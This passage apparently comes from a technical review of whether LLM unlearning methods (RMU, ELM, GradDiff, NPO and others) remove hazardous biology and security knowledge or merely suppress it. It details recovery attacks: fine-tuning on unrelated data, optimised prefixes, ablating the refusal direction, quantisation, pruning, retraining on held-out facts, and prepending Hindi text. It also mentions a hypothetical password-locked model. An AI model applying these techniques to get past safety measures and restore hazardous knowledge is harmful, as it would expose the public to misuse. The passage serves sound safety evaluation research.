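Fine-tuning on data further from biology than a retain set also weakens RMU's unlearning. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned each of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The original model scores 73.2% on the biology questions.

| Method | Biology, before | Biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
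|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

ILU is an addition meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning. IDK-AP trains a model to reply that it does not know. GradDiff raises the model's prediction loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. For RMU, training on mathematics closed 92% of the gap, the same share that training on ten retain-set examples had closed on Zephyr-7B.

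ILU-RMU does not seem to be refusing to give answers it knows. Deleting the direction that controls refusals cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its biology score did not rise. The statistical uncertainty allows for a gain of at most 1.4 points.

### Did the test supply the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that tests of this kind may put knowledge into a model instead of finding it there. Their main example is the optimised prefix that raised RMU's score on Zephyr-7B to 53.9%. It had about 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could carry

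$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

They estimate that answering 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430$ bits of information, which would just fit. The real requirement is lower, because guessing already gets a quarter of the answers right. In information-theoretic terms, raising accuracy from 25% to 55% takes a minimum of about 380 bits.

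To show that this can happen in practice, they trained a copy of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the test questions until it overfitted. They then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on this copy, and placed the prefix before every question to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had never undergone unlearning and so had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

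This is a good reason not to treat a rise from an optimised prefix as proof of recovery, but it is weaker evidence that the prefix contained answers. A model with one billion parameters may know more biology than its score suggests but be poor at naming the right letter, and the prefix may have helped it do that. Optimising another prefix on a copy that had not seen the test would help separate the two explanations. The bit count doesn't settle the question, because it measures how much a prefix could hold, not how much it does hold. By the same count, the choice of which 0.9% of Zephyr-7B's weights to delete could hold hundreds of millions of bits.

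Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score on questions about facts it never learned. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on between 100 and 500 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU, a benchmark newer than the model. Phi-1.5 then did significantly better on questions it had not seen. They concluded that the questions contain cues that help a model pick the right option without knowing the facts.

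Such cues could have inflated the NPO and DPO results on Zephyr-7B, because Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned those two models on multiple-choice questions. The RMU model trained on the text of biology papers, which offers no practice in spotting the right option. (Feng and colleagues also attribute RMU's 62.4% to five retain-set examples. It came from five forget-set examples, so their objection applies to it more than they thought. The 61.6% came from the retain set.)

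Several results make it unlikely that fine-tuning taught the RMU models most of the answers they recovered. The school mathematics used for fine-tuning contains no virology. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the random-vector model on five examples about computer security, which raised its biology score from 26.8% to 58.1%.

One experiment includes a control for how much a model learns from the hazardous text itself. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same training on 50 forget-set documents. The RMU version's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, almost matching the original model's 69.8%. Little of this gain is likely to be new learning, because three of the eleven methods had left the model practically unchanged, and those versions gained only 0 to 0.7 points from the same documents.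 Each had been getting about 380 questions wrong, so if the documents taught answers at any useful rate, each should have gained far more than about nine correct answers. It would be odd if the 50 documents covered hundreds of the answers that RMU had suppressed but hardly any that the original model lacked.

### Did training repair a broken model?

GradDiff's recovery in the mathematics experiment needs a different explanation from RMU's. Before fine-tuning, the GradDiff model scored 24.9% on MMLU, no better than guessing, so it could not answer general questions. Afterwards it scored 54.7% on MMLU and 54.1% on biology. Mathematics problems don't teach biology or general knowledge, so the weights had kept a good deal of general knowledge, but this doesn't show that they had also kept the hazardous knowledge.

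The right baseline for a repaired model is not 25% but the score $q$ of a healthy model that had never read the forget set. Such a model would still get some WMDP questions right, from ordinary biology and from cues in the options, so only the part of a recovered score above $q$ is evidence of forgotten facts. If $q$ were 50% for Llama-3-8B, GradDiff's 54.1% would include almost no such evidence. If $q$ were 35%, about half of what the original model had above $q$ would be back. Finding $q$ would require training such a model.

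For RMU the uncertainty about $q$ matters much less. It reached 69.5%, against 73.2% for the original. However many of the original's correct answers depended on hazardous facts, at most 3.7 points are missing from the total. Its MMLU score was 62.5% before the mathematics training and fell during it, so general repair did not drive the rise. (RMU does harm ordinary biology as well, and some of the recovered answers must come from there.)

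A broken model can also make unlearning look permanent. *Gradient ascent* trains a model to predict the forget set as badly as possible. Ataee and Triantafillou found that Llama-3.1-8B, after gradient ascent, scored 24.7% on biology both before and after training on the 50 documents. Judged by biology alone, this is the best result of any method, but the model also scored only 26.8% on general questions before the training and 28.7% after it, so it could not have shown the biology knowledge even if it still had it. Gradient ascent was less permanent on Zephyr-7B, where the same amount of training raised the average score over biology and computer security by 16.5 points.

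Their framework, TRIAGE, helps to recognise this kind of collapse. For each weight $\theta_i$ and a collection of texts $C$, it averages the squared slope of the model's prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2 .$$

A large $F_i$ means that a small change in that weight strongly affects predictions on $C$. TRIAGE computes these values for the original and unlearned models and measures how far they shift overall on three kinds of text: the forget set, harmless text from the same field, and Wikipedia articles. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2%, respectively. For gradient ascent, they were 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%, so the damage was greatest on text unrelated to the target.

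Among the eleven versions, those with a larger internal shift on the forget set tended to recover more when trained on it (a rank correlation of 0.65), partly because the three nearly unchanged models had nothing to recover. Even so, a large internal shift on hazardous text is not evidence that the knowledge is gone. RMU had one of the largest shifts and recovered more than any method except the closely related Adaptive-RMU.

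### Correct letters without correct reasons

Nearly all the scores so far come from comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. A model can favour the right letter and still be unable to write a sensible sentence about the subject. When Feng and colleagues scored the text that the RMU model generated after the optimised prefix, its accuracy was 26.3%, compared with 53.9% when they scored the letters. The scoring method also affected the fine-tuning results, especially for NPO, which recovered much less when they compared the probabilities of the full text of the answer options.

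The format of the prompt can matter as much. In one of the ablation experiments on Zephyr-7B, Łucki and colleagues replaced the usual difference between averages with the direction in which the activations varied most. The RMU model then scored 53.7% with chat markers in the prompt and 34.1% without them.

In the experiment on six versions of Llama-3-8B, directional ablation raised RMU's score from 28.0% to 53.9% and ILU-RMU's from 34.3% to 57.9%. To check the reasoning, the researcher had the models write out answers, then sorted samples of them by whether the explanation supported the correct option. For comparison, the check also covered questions the models had answered correctly both before and after ablation.

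| Answers | Sound reasoning | Right option, unsupported | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, changed by ablation | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, changed by ablation | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

In the original Llama model, about 6.7% of explanations were contradictory. So most of the incoherence seems to come from damage that unlearning did to the models, and it affected old correct answers nearly as much as new ones. The remaining difference in sound reasoning is 23 percentage points for RMU and 13 for ILU-RMU, from small samples.

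We should expect some unsupported answers from guessing. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is $k + (1-k)/4$. A score of 53.9% then corresponds to $k \approx 0.39$, and more than a quarter of the correct answers are luck. But random guessing on all 1,273 questions would almost always score within four points of 25%, so a model that scores 53.9% has some information about which options are right, even if it explains them badly.

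How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the concern is misuse, the test should show whether the model can give usable answers, and letter scores overstate that. If the question is whether knowledge was removed or hidden, correct letters are still evidence that it was hidden, even when the explanations after them are garbled, as long as the score is well above what cues and general knowledge would give. Directional ablation raised the NPO model's score from 26.6% to 56.4%, and random directions had no such effect, so its weights contain something about the answers. But the model wrote incoherent text whatever the question was, so nobody could get those answers from it in words.

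### Rounding and deleting weights

In the experiments on Zephyr-7B, the researchers used hazardous text to choose which weights to prune. The pruning was therefore not wholly independent of the forgotten material, even though a common reply to the worry about new information is that pruning adds no facts to a model. Rounding the weights requires no text.

*Quantisation* stores each weight with less precision so that a model needs less memory. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that 4-bit quantisation, which limits each weight to one of 16 values, can bring back much of what a model has supposedly unlearned. Suppose these values are 0.01 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0318. Both numbers round to 0.03, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, the 256 values are about 0.0006 apart, so more of the change remains.

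A later experiment repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset. One copy of the model was trained on all the authors, and a second copy was never trained on those in the forget set. The researcher applied three unlearning methods to the first copy and measured the average probability it gave to the correct written answers. Before unlearning, this was 0.992. The second copy, a baseline for a working model that lacks the knowledge, gave 0.104.

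| | GradDiff | RMU | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 0.028 | 0.067 | 0.088 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 0.033 | 0.083 | 0.096 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.672 | 0.649 | 0.210 |
| Smallest 20% of weights set to zero | 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.333 |
| Smallest 30% of weights set to zero | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.935 |

SimNPO, a simpler relative of NPO, had changed the weights slightly more than twice as much as GradDiff had, which fits with its better resistance to rounding. The pruning in this experiment also used no data. It went only by the size of the weights, deleting the smallest first, and GradDiff had made many of its largest changes to very small weights.

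For GradDiff and RMU, these recoveries hold up against all three objections. Rounding weights or deleting the smallest ones can't add information about an invented author. Pruning did restore some of GradDiff's general ability, which rose from 0.465 to 0.637 on the experiment's own scale, but the copy that had never seen the authors scored about the same (0.648) and gave the correct answers a probability of only 0.104. The recoveries are measured on whole written answers, so they can't come from guessing the right letter on a multiple-choice question. SimNPO's 0.210 after rounding is less convincing, but its 0.935 after heavier pruning leaves little doubt.

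The models had learned about these authors in a recent round of fine-tuning, and such facts may be easier to hide and restore than knowledge from the original training. The best evidence that hazardous biology knowledge survived is that RMU recovered to within three or four points of the original model after training on ten retain-set examples or on school mathematics. Neither new facts nor general repair explains that recovery well. The scores count only the answer letters the model chose, but in a smaller check of written answers after the mathematics training, its reasoning was the same mixture of sound and garbled as after ablation. Most of the old information was therefore still in RMU's weights, even if the model could not always put it into words. The partial recoveries of NPO, IDK-AP and GradDiff on the biology questions are weaker evidence, because nobody knows how well an undamaged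 model without the hazardous facts would have scored.

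## Dates and birthdays: testing whether facts are still in the weights

In most of the recoveries described so far, the fine-tuning might have taught the model some of the answers, or an undamaged model without the hazardous facts might have scored nearly as well. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that makes both explanations less likely. They also defined what it would mean for a fact to be gone in terms of the weights, because they regard linear probes as too weak to detect information stored there.

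### Removal as zero mutual information

Deeb and Roger explain their definition with the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO), which is 1948. Imagine a second world in which it is 1949. Books and web pages there give the other year, and a model trained on them ends up with slightly different weights. Now apply the same unlearning method in both worlds. If it removes the fact, nobody can tell from the unlearned weights which world a model comes from. The weights may still differ, because training involves chance, but the difference must not depend on the answer. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, removal means

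$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0 .$$

If both years are equally likely at the outset, the weights can hold at most one bit about $Y$. Suppose someone who studies the unlearned weights can name the right year 75% of the time. The mutual information is then at least

$$1 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 + 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits},$$

so some of the information has survived. Someone who is right only 25% of the time has the same 0.19 bits, since reversing every guess would make 75% of them correct. An accuracy well below guessing is therefore also evidence that the weights still hold something.

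This standard is narrower than Golatkar's, which compares the model with one that never trained on the data. Here the weights may reveal that the model once read about the WHO, as long as they don't reveal the year. The definition also applies only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows what the WHO is can rule out most of history, but can't use that knowledge to choose between two neighbouring years.

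### Retraining on T

Measuring this quantity directly would require training many models on different versions of history. Deeb and Roger estimate it with a procedure they call *retraining on T*:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that knowing all but one of them does not help anyone guess the last.
2. Divide them at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
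4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the correct answers in T.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.

Suppose T contains the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain (1975), and V contains the year Pac-Man came out (1980). Learning the first date doesn't help the model infer the second. If retraining on T makes the model good at the questions in V, the answers must already have been in its weights. Retraining can bring them out because the same unlearning suppressed both sets, and training that undoes the suppression for T tends to undo it for V too.

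Because the facts are independent, the test can also use much more training than the ten examples that undid RMU on Zephyr-7B. Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 facts for six passes, tried six learning rates and kept the best result. An older kind of test retrains a model on the forgotten facts and counts the steps until it recalls them. Deeb and Roger object that this test lacks a baseline, since nobody knows how many steps would distinguish a hidden fact from one that was gone.

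Formally, the test is a contest between a developer, who chooses the unlearning method, and an attacker, who gets the unlearned model and T. The best method is

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{A}\; \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(A_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\big],$$

where $A$ ranges over every attack that uses only those two things. Retraining is one such attack. High accuracy on V therefore shows that the weights kept the information, while low accuracy shows only that this attack failed to get it out.

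Deeb and Roger summarise the outcome as a *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}} .$$

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise its score too. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's score divided by the original model's, so it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one 52.8%, the recovery rate is 88%, but only 79% of the accuracy above the 25% guessing level has returned.

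### Facts from pretraining

Deeb and Roger built four datasets of four-option questions, each split into five parts of 157 questions. They used four parts as T and one as V, and ran each test with two different choices of V.

| Dataset | Facts | Why T should not reveal V | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Each event has its own date | Pretraining |
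| MMLU | General knowledge | T and V cover different subjects | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous biology and computer security | Filtering removed overlapping questions | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | The years are random | Fine-tuning |

Pretraining is a language model's first and longest round of training, on a huge collection of text. Many of the WMDP questions relied on the same fact or skill, so filtering left only 785 of the 3,260 biology and computer security questions.

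The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff and Random Incorrect Answer (RIA), which trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option. The unlearning text was ordinary prose, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

For all three datasets of pretrained facts, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Sampling error on each accuracy is at most about 5.5 points, far too little to change the conclusion. Stronger unlearning did not help much either. On the Years dataset, retraining still brought back most of the dates after RMU's strength was increased until retain accuracy fell to 25%. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy of the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released, on which probes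 had found almost nothing.

### Facts from fine-tuning

The results for birthdays were different. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but GradDiff's and RIA's were below 35%. If the original model knows nearly every birthday, guessing alone produces a recovery rate of about 25%, so these two methods left little for retraining to recover.

To check that T taught nothing about V, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Their best attempt reached 31.2% accuracy. With 157 questions, guessing has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the best of several attempts will usually be somewhat above the average, so this result is consistent with guessing.

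In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining recovered the information after all three methods, but some names appeared in the dataset more than once with different birthdays. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find this mistake, and correcting it reversed the result. Before the correction, Roger (2024) wrote in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that no technique came close to halving the accuracy on any of the four datasets, which is no longer true of the birthdays dataset.

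Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) similarly proposes that invented facts are fairly isolated, so unlearning them can amount to reversing the fine-tuning, whereas pretrained knowledge is entangled with other things the model needs. Its experiments used models that process both images and text, and compared real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones. Performance on the invented items collapsed much faster during unlearning.

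This is a problem for benchmarks. *PULSE* (2025) points out that three well-known ones, TOFU, MUSE and MLLMU-Bench, test only knowledge added by fine-tuning, so a method could do well on all three and still fail to remove hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining. Even its success on invented facts may be overstated. In the experiment described earlier, rounding the weights to 4 bits restored much of what GradDiff had suppressed about TOFU's fictional authors, and Deeb and Roger used only retraining to try to recover their birthday facts.

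Still, invented facts allow a control that real ones don't. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, retrained unlearned models on some of TOFU's forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned about any of these authors and subtracted its rate of apparent recovery from theirs. TOFU needs this correction because of the cues that Feng and colleagues found in its questions.

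Nobody can do the same for the Years dataset with Llama 3, because its pretraining data covered those events, so whether T and V are independent there is a matter of judgement. They may not be fully independent for WMDP. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, examined 28 computer security questions after a similar test. Among the 21 on which retraining had raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other seven. Retraining on T could therefore teach a model to pick long answers, which would raise its accuracy on V even if it lacked the relevant knowledge. But the sample is tiny, and this habit is unlikely to explain recovery rates of 88% on three different datasets.

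### A model built to hide birthdays

Deeb and Roger also tried their test on a model whose weights were certain to contain the facts. They froze the upper half of its layers and trained the lower half on invented birthdays until the model got 98% of them right. Then they froze the lower half and used GradDiff on the upper half to make the model unlearn some of the birthdays. The weights that had learned the birthdays did not change, so putting the old upper half back would have restored the 98% accuracy.

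They wanted the hiding to be as selective as possible, so they used other invented birthdays as the retain set. The model had to withhold some people's birth years and give others', so making it less likely to state birth years in general would not have been enough. This took many attempts. The final accuracy was 35% on the birthdays the model was meant to forget and 82% on those it was meant to keep.

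Retraining on T quickly raised the 35% to 83%, about the level of the birthdays it was meant to keep. The test can therefore find hidden birthdays even when the hiding is selective. This makes the low recovery rates in the main experiment more informative. GradDiff hid the birthdays when it could change only the upper half of the model, and retraining exposed them. When it could change every layer, retraining found little. (The retain sets also differed, so this is not a perfectly controlled comparison.)

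Deeb and Roger warn that the test could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, such as a different layer. Retraining would then recover the facts in T but leave those in V hidden. The discussion under Roger's post describes another case, in which a model resists fine-tuning and gives its hazardous knowledge only when the prompt contains a password. The test would miss that knowledge even though it was still in the weights. Known defences against fine-tuning have not been that strong. One of them, RepNoise, failed once Deeb and Roger tried enough learning rates and training lengths.

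A commenter worried, conversely, that the test might be too strict. Cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model might leave a hole so distinctive in shape that a little fine-tuning would fill it in. The reply was that an attacker could use such a hole too. The definition also implies that if the hole's shape depends on what was removed, the weights still carry information about it.

### Repeating the test with more methods

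Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, applied the test to six methods, including their own, KUnBR. KUnBR moves blocks of layers from an unlearned model back into the original, freezes everything else and unlearns again, so that other layers can't change in a block's place. Before unlearning, their Llama-3-8B-Instruct model scored 63.2% on Years and 99.3% on the birthdays.

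| Method | Years, after unlearning | Years, after retraining | Birthdays, after unlearning | Birthdays, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.9% | 50.6% | 23.5% | 87.2% |
| GradDiff | 25.9% | 68.3% | 64.9% | 80.2% |
| RMU | 24.2% | 68.3% | 36.3% | 88.5% |
| RIA | 18.3% | 65.8% | 61.7% | 73.8% |
| NPO | 26.5% | 67.7% | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| KUnBR | 25.9% | 36.0% | 36.9% | 43.9% |

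The Years results agree with Deeb and Roger's, but the birthday results do not. GradDiff and RIA are a weak test because they had left most of the birthdays in place. Gradient ascent gives stronger evidence, since it had brought accuracy down to guessing and retraining restored 87.2%. The contrast between the two kinds of facts was clearer on Zephyr-7B, where GradDiff's score on Years returned to its original level but its score on the birthdays reached only 46.5%, about half of the original 96.1%. The choice of model and the strength of unlearning may both matter. If Guo and colleagues used the list with duplicate names, that could also account for the difference. Deeb and Roger's contrast is therefore plausible but less secure than their finding about pretrained facts.

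Guo and colleagues measure recovery as the gain in accuracy from retraining, which can mislead. On the birthdays, NPO and KUnBR both gained 7.0 points, but NPO ended at 78.3% and KUnBR at 43.9%, because NPO had removed so little. Dividing these final scores by the original score gives 79% and 44%. KUnBR's results also depended heavily on its settings. On Years, its accuracy after retraining ranged from 15.2% to 50.0% across twelve configurations. The lowest figure is nearly three standard errors below the accuracy expected from guessing, so even that model may have kept some information about which answers to avoid.

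### When retraining recovers almost nothing

Sondej and Yang attribute the high recovery rates to what T and V have in common. By their estimate, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France weakens a model's memory that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much. Unlearning thus damages mechanisms that many facts share, and retraining on any of those facts restores them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) similarly attributes such recoveries to shared sentence structure. In Sondej and Yang's experiments, unlearning that raised the loss on ordinary text by even 0.1% tended to be reversible. Their method, CIR, avoids this damage by removing components common to many texts from the activations and gradients before computing each weight update.

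*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* combines CIR with MCU, an addition it introduces for RMU and similar methods. MCU steers unlearning towards directions in which the activations vary little. On Years, Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 68.4%. Plain RMU lowered this to 33.0%, and retraining on T brought it back to 64.3%. With CIR and MCU added, the score was 31.7% before retraining and 33.7% after it. Both versions reduced general knowledge about equally, with MMLU falling from 65.1% to about 57%. A combination with another unlearning loss did better on hazardous biology. Retraining raised accuracy only from 22.8% to 26.4%, compared with 64.0% originally, and MMLU fell by less than a point.

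A simplified mathematical model in the same paper predicts this resistance. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the activations along direction $k$. After $T_r$ steps of retraining, the share of the unlearning that has been undone along that direction is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. If retraining has undone 99% of the change along one direction, it has undone only about 4.5% along another with a hundredth of the variance. The directions with high variance are those that many facts share. Along the others, each fact pulls the weights its own way, and the pulls from the facts in T largely cancel out.

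This result could mean that the dates are gone, but we would also expect it from Deeb and Roger's warning. Their test relies on whatever T and V share. If a method changes only what is specific to each fact, retraining on T won't bring back the answers in V, even if the weights still hold them. The paper leaves some other recovery tests, such as rounding the weights, to future work. Until MCU passes them, its low scores are good evidence that it resists retraining but weaker evidence that it removes the facts.

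Retraining on the forgotten fact itself can get around the difficulty, given a proper baseline. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built such a baseline with 576 invented facts and a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some copies of the model learned a given fact, while control copies trained on the same name, possible answers and sentence forms, but never the correct pairing. All copies then trained on about 3,000 other facts, which made them partly forget the first ones, and finally on the fact in question.

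The copies that had once learned a fact relearned it faster. The odds they gave the right answer grew by about 19% more than in the controls, averaged over several points in the first 16 updates. They also needed roughly 18% fewer updates than for facts they had never seen. Copies that had learned a wrong answer to the same question did not have this advantage. The copies that had learned a fact also started slightly ahead because the forgetting was incomplete, but their advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for that.

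This approach doesn't rely on the recovery of one fact helping to recover another, so it might detect facts that a method has hidden separately. But it requires control over what the model originally learned, which an auditor of a finished model rarely has. The savings are also small averages over many facts, so they would be little evidence about any single one.

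## ELM and memorised biographies: when the prompt decides what a probe can find

Most of the recoveries described so far required changing a model's activations or weights. In two other cases, the weights stay the same, and a probe finds almost nothing or a great deal depending on the input text. The first case involves unlearned models, and the second involves models that nobody had tried to make forget anything.

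### How ELM works

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, introduced Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), an unlearning method that trains a model to continue hazardous text as a novice would. It uses the model's own predictions to work out what a novice would write. Suppose the model reads a passage about bioweapons twice, once after an introduction saying that the writer is a specialist in the subject ($c_-$) and once after an introduction saying that the writer knows nothing about it ($c_+$). If a certain next word is much more probable after the first introduction than after the second, the word is a sign of expertise, and ELM makes it less likely. For each next word $x_t$, the training target is

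$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t) \;\propto\; P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+)}{P(x_t \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta},$$

where all the probabilities come from the original model and also depend on the preceding text. The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength. Gandikota and colleagues used 500, which is extreme. A word that is only 1% more probable for the novice than for the expert gains a factor of $1.01^{500} \approx 145$ over a word that is equally probable for both.

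Training moves the model's predictions towards this target on the forget set and keeps them close to the original model's on a retain set. For smaller models, a third term in the loss keeps the text fluent, and the model also learns to suggest a change of subject.

RMU specifies what the activations at one layer should look like, whereas ELM specifies only the output predictions, and training determines how the model produces them. However, Gandikota and colleagues changed only layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, using *low-rank adapters*, which are small corrections added to the existing weight matrices. As with RMU, nearly all of the original weights remain.

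ELM lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.7%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 56.6%. Gandikota and colleagues trained linear probes the same way Li and colleagues had for RMU, and the probes scored near chance at every layer. An automated search for adversarial prompts ran for more than 5,000 steps without getting the model to write about the erased topics.

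On hazardous text, both RMU and ELM produced activations of unusual length in the early layers. The lengths stayed unusual to the end of the network in the RMU model but returned to normal in the middle layers of the ELM model. Gandikota and colleagues also read this as a sign of successful removal. It at least rules out a long junk vector in the later layers as the reason their probes failed. They acknowledged that they had tested the method only in English.

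### Hindi text in front of the question

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, asked unlearned models the WMDP biology questions in 17 altered forms. They had another model rewrite the questions as poems or conversations, remove technical terms or translate them into other languages. In three versions, they left the question unchanged and put irrelevant text before it, in English, Latin or Hindi. The Hindi text is a few paragraphs of placeholder prose for page designers and includes a statement that it contains no real information.

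On the unaltered questions, the ELM version of Zephyr-7B chose the right option about 30% of the time. When the Hindi text came before the questions, it scored 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. It scored almost the same, 57.1%, when the researchers took the highest-scoring of the four answer letters instead of the model's written answer. The accuracy of their residual stream probes rose too. The weights and questions were the same, so whether the probes found the knowledge depended on the Hindi text.

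The Hindi text did not supply the answers to the roughly 345 additional questions the model got right. The same few paragraphs preceded all of them and contain no biology. Feng and colleagues' objection to optimised prefixes does not apply either, because nobody had adjusted the text to raise the score. Picking the best of 17 prompts conveys at most $\log_2 17 \approx 4$ bits of information about the answers, which would take hundreds of bits to specify.

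The effect appeared in every ELM model that Jang and colleagues tested. The table compares the ELM models' scores from a separate run, in which Zephyr-7B did slightly worse, with those Gandikota and colleagues measured for the original models.

| Model | Before ELM | After ELM | With English text first | With Latin text first | With Hindi text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4% | 30.2% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 55.1% |
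| Mistral-7B | 67.6% | 28.9% | 30.6% | 30.3% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2% | 34.5% | 40.8% | 34.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3% | 33.0% | 39.6% | 35.8% | 53.7% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that ELM suppresses knowledge at the output without removing it from the model's internal representations. The probe results don't fit well with suppression at the output. If the model computed the answers and suppressed them only at the end, probes on the plain questions should have found them at an earlier layer. It is more likely that the edited early layers prevent the later ones from retrieving the answers at all, and that the Hindi text somehow keeps the edit from taking effect.

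It is unclear why Hindi works so well. The language may matter, because ELM's training texts were in English. But English and Latin text also helped a little in most of the models, so language can't be the whole explanation. Length may also matter. Gandikota and colleagues trained on passages of at most 700 characters, and Hindi takes many more tokens per character than English in these models, so the question may have come much later in the text than anything in ELM's training. A much longer English preface would test this. Translating the question itself into Hindi left the Zephyr-7B score at 29%, but this is weak evidence unless the original model can answer biology questions in Hindi.

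Gandikota and colleagues had also fine-tuned their Zephyr-7B model on the forget set, which raised its biology score from 29.7% to 42.2%. They concluded that erased knowledge could come back but was harder to restore. In this case, a few paragraphs of irrelevant text recovered more than training on the hazardous material did.

### RMU under the same prompts

These changes to the prompt barely affected RMU's scores. The released Zephyr-7B model, which Li and colleagues had probed, scored 30.2% on the plain questions, 30.7% after the Hindi text, and between 27.4% and 33.4% on the other altered versions. Jang and colleagues also repeated the probe test and found no meaningful information at any layer, with or without the Hindi text. They took RMU's results as a sign of robust knowledge removal.

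Their own data give some reason to doubt this. The RMU model replied with one of the four letters to only 37% of the plain questions, and on those it was right 39% of the time, about seven standard errors above guessing. On the rest, where the researchers had to read the answer from the letters' scores, it was right 25% of the time. The overall figure of 30% therefore combines questions that the model can partly answer with questions on which it does no better than guessing. The first group may contain fewer of the words that set off RMU's junk.

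Fine-tuning gives much clearer evidence. As described above, this same Zephyr-7B model recovered to 61.6% after training on ten examples of unrelated text. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five kinds of prompt attack and six ways of tampering with the model, including disturbing its activations, pruning and fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues took several of their models from the same collection. The original Llama model scored 70%.

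| Method | Plain question | Hindi text first | Best of five prompt attacks | Best of six tampering attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 27.6% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation Rerouting | 32.4% | 32.3% | 28% | 66% |
| PB&J | 32.3% | 32.2% | 32% | 64% |
| TAR | 27.1% | 31.0% | 29% | 36% |

(Jang and colleagues measured the first two columns and Che and colleagues the last two, not always on models from the same stage of training.)

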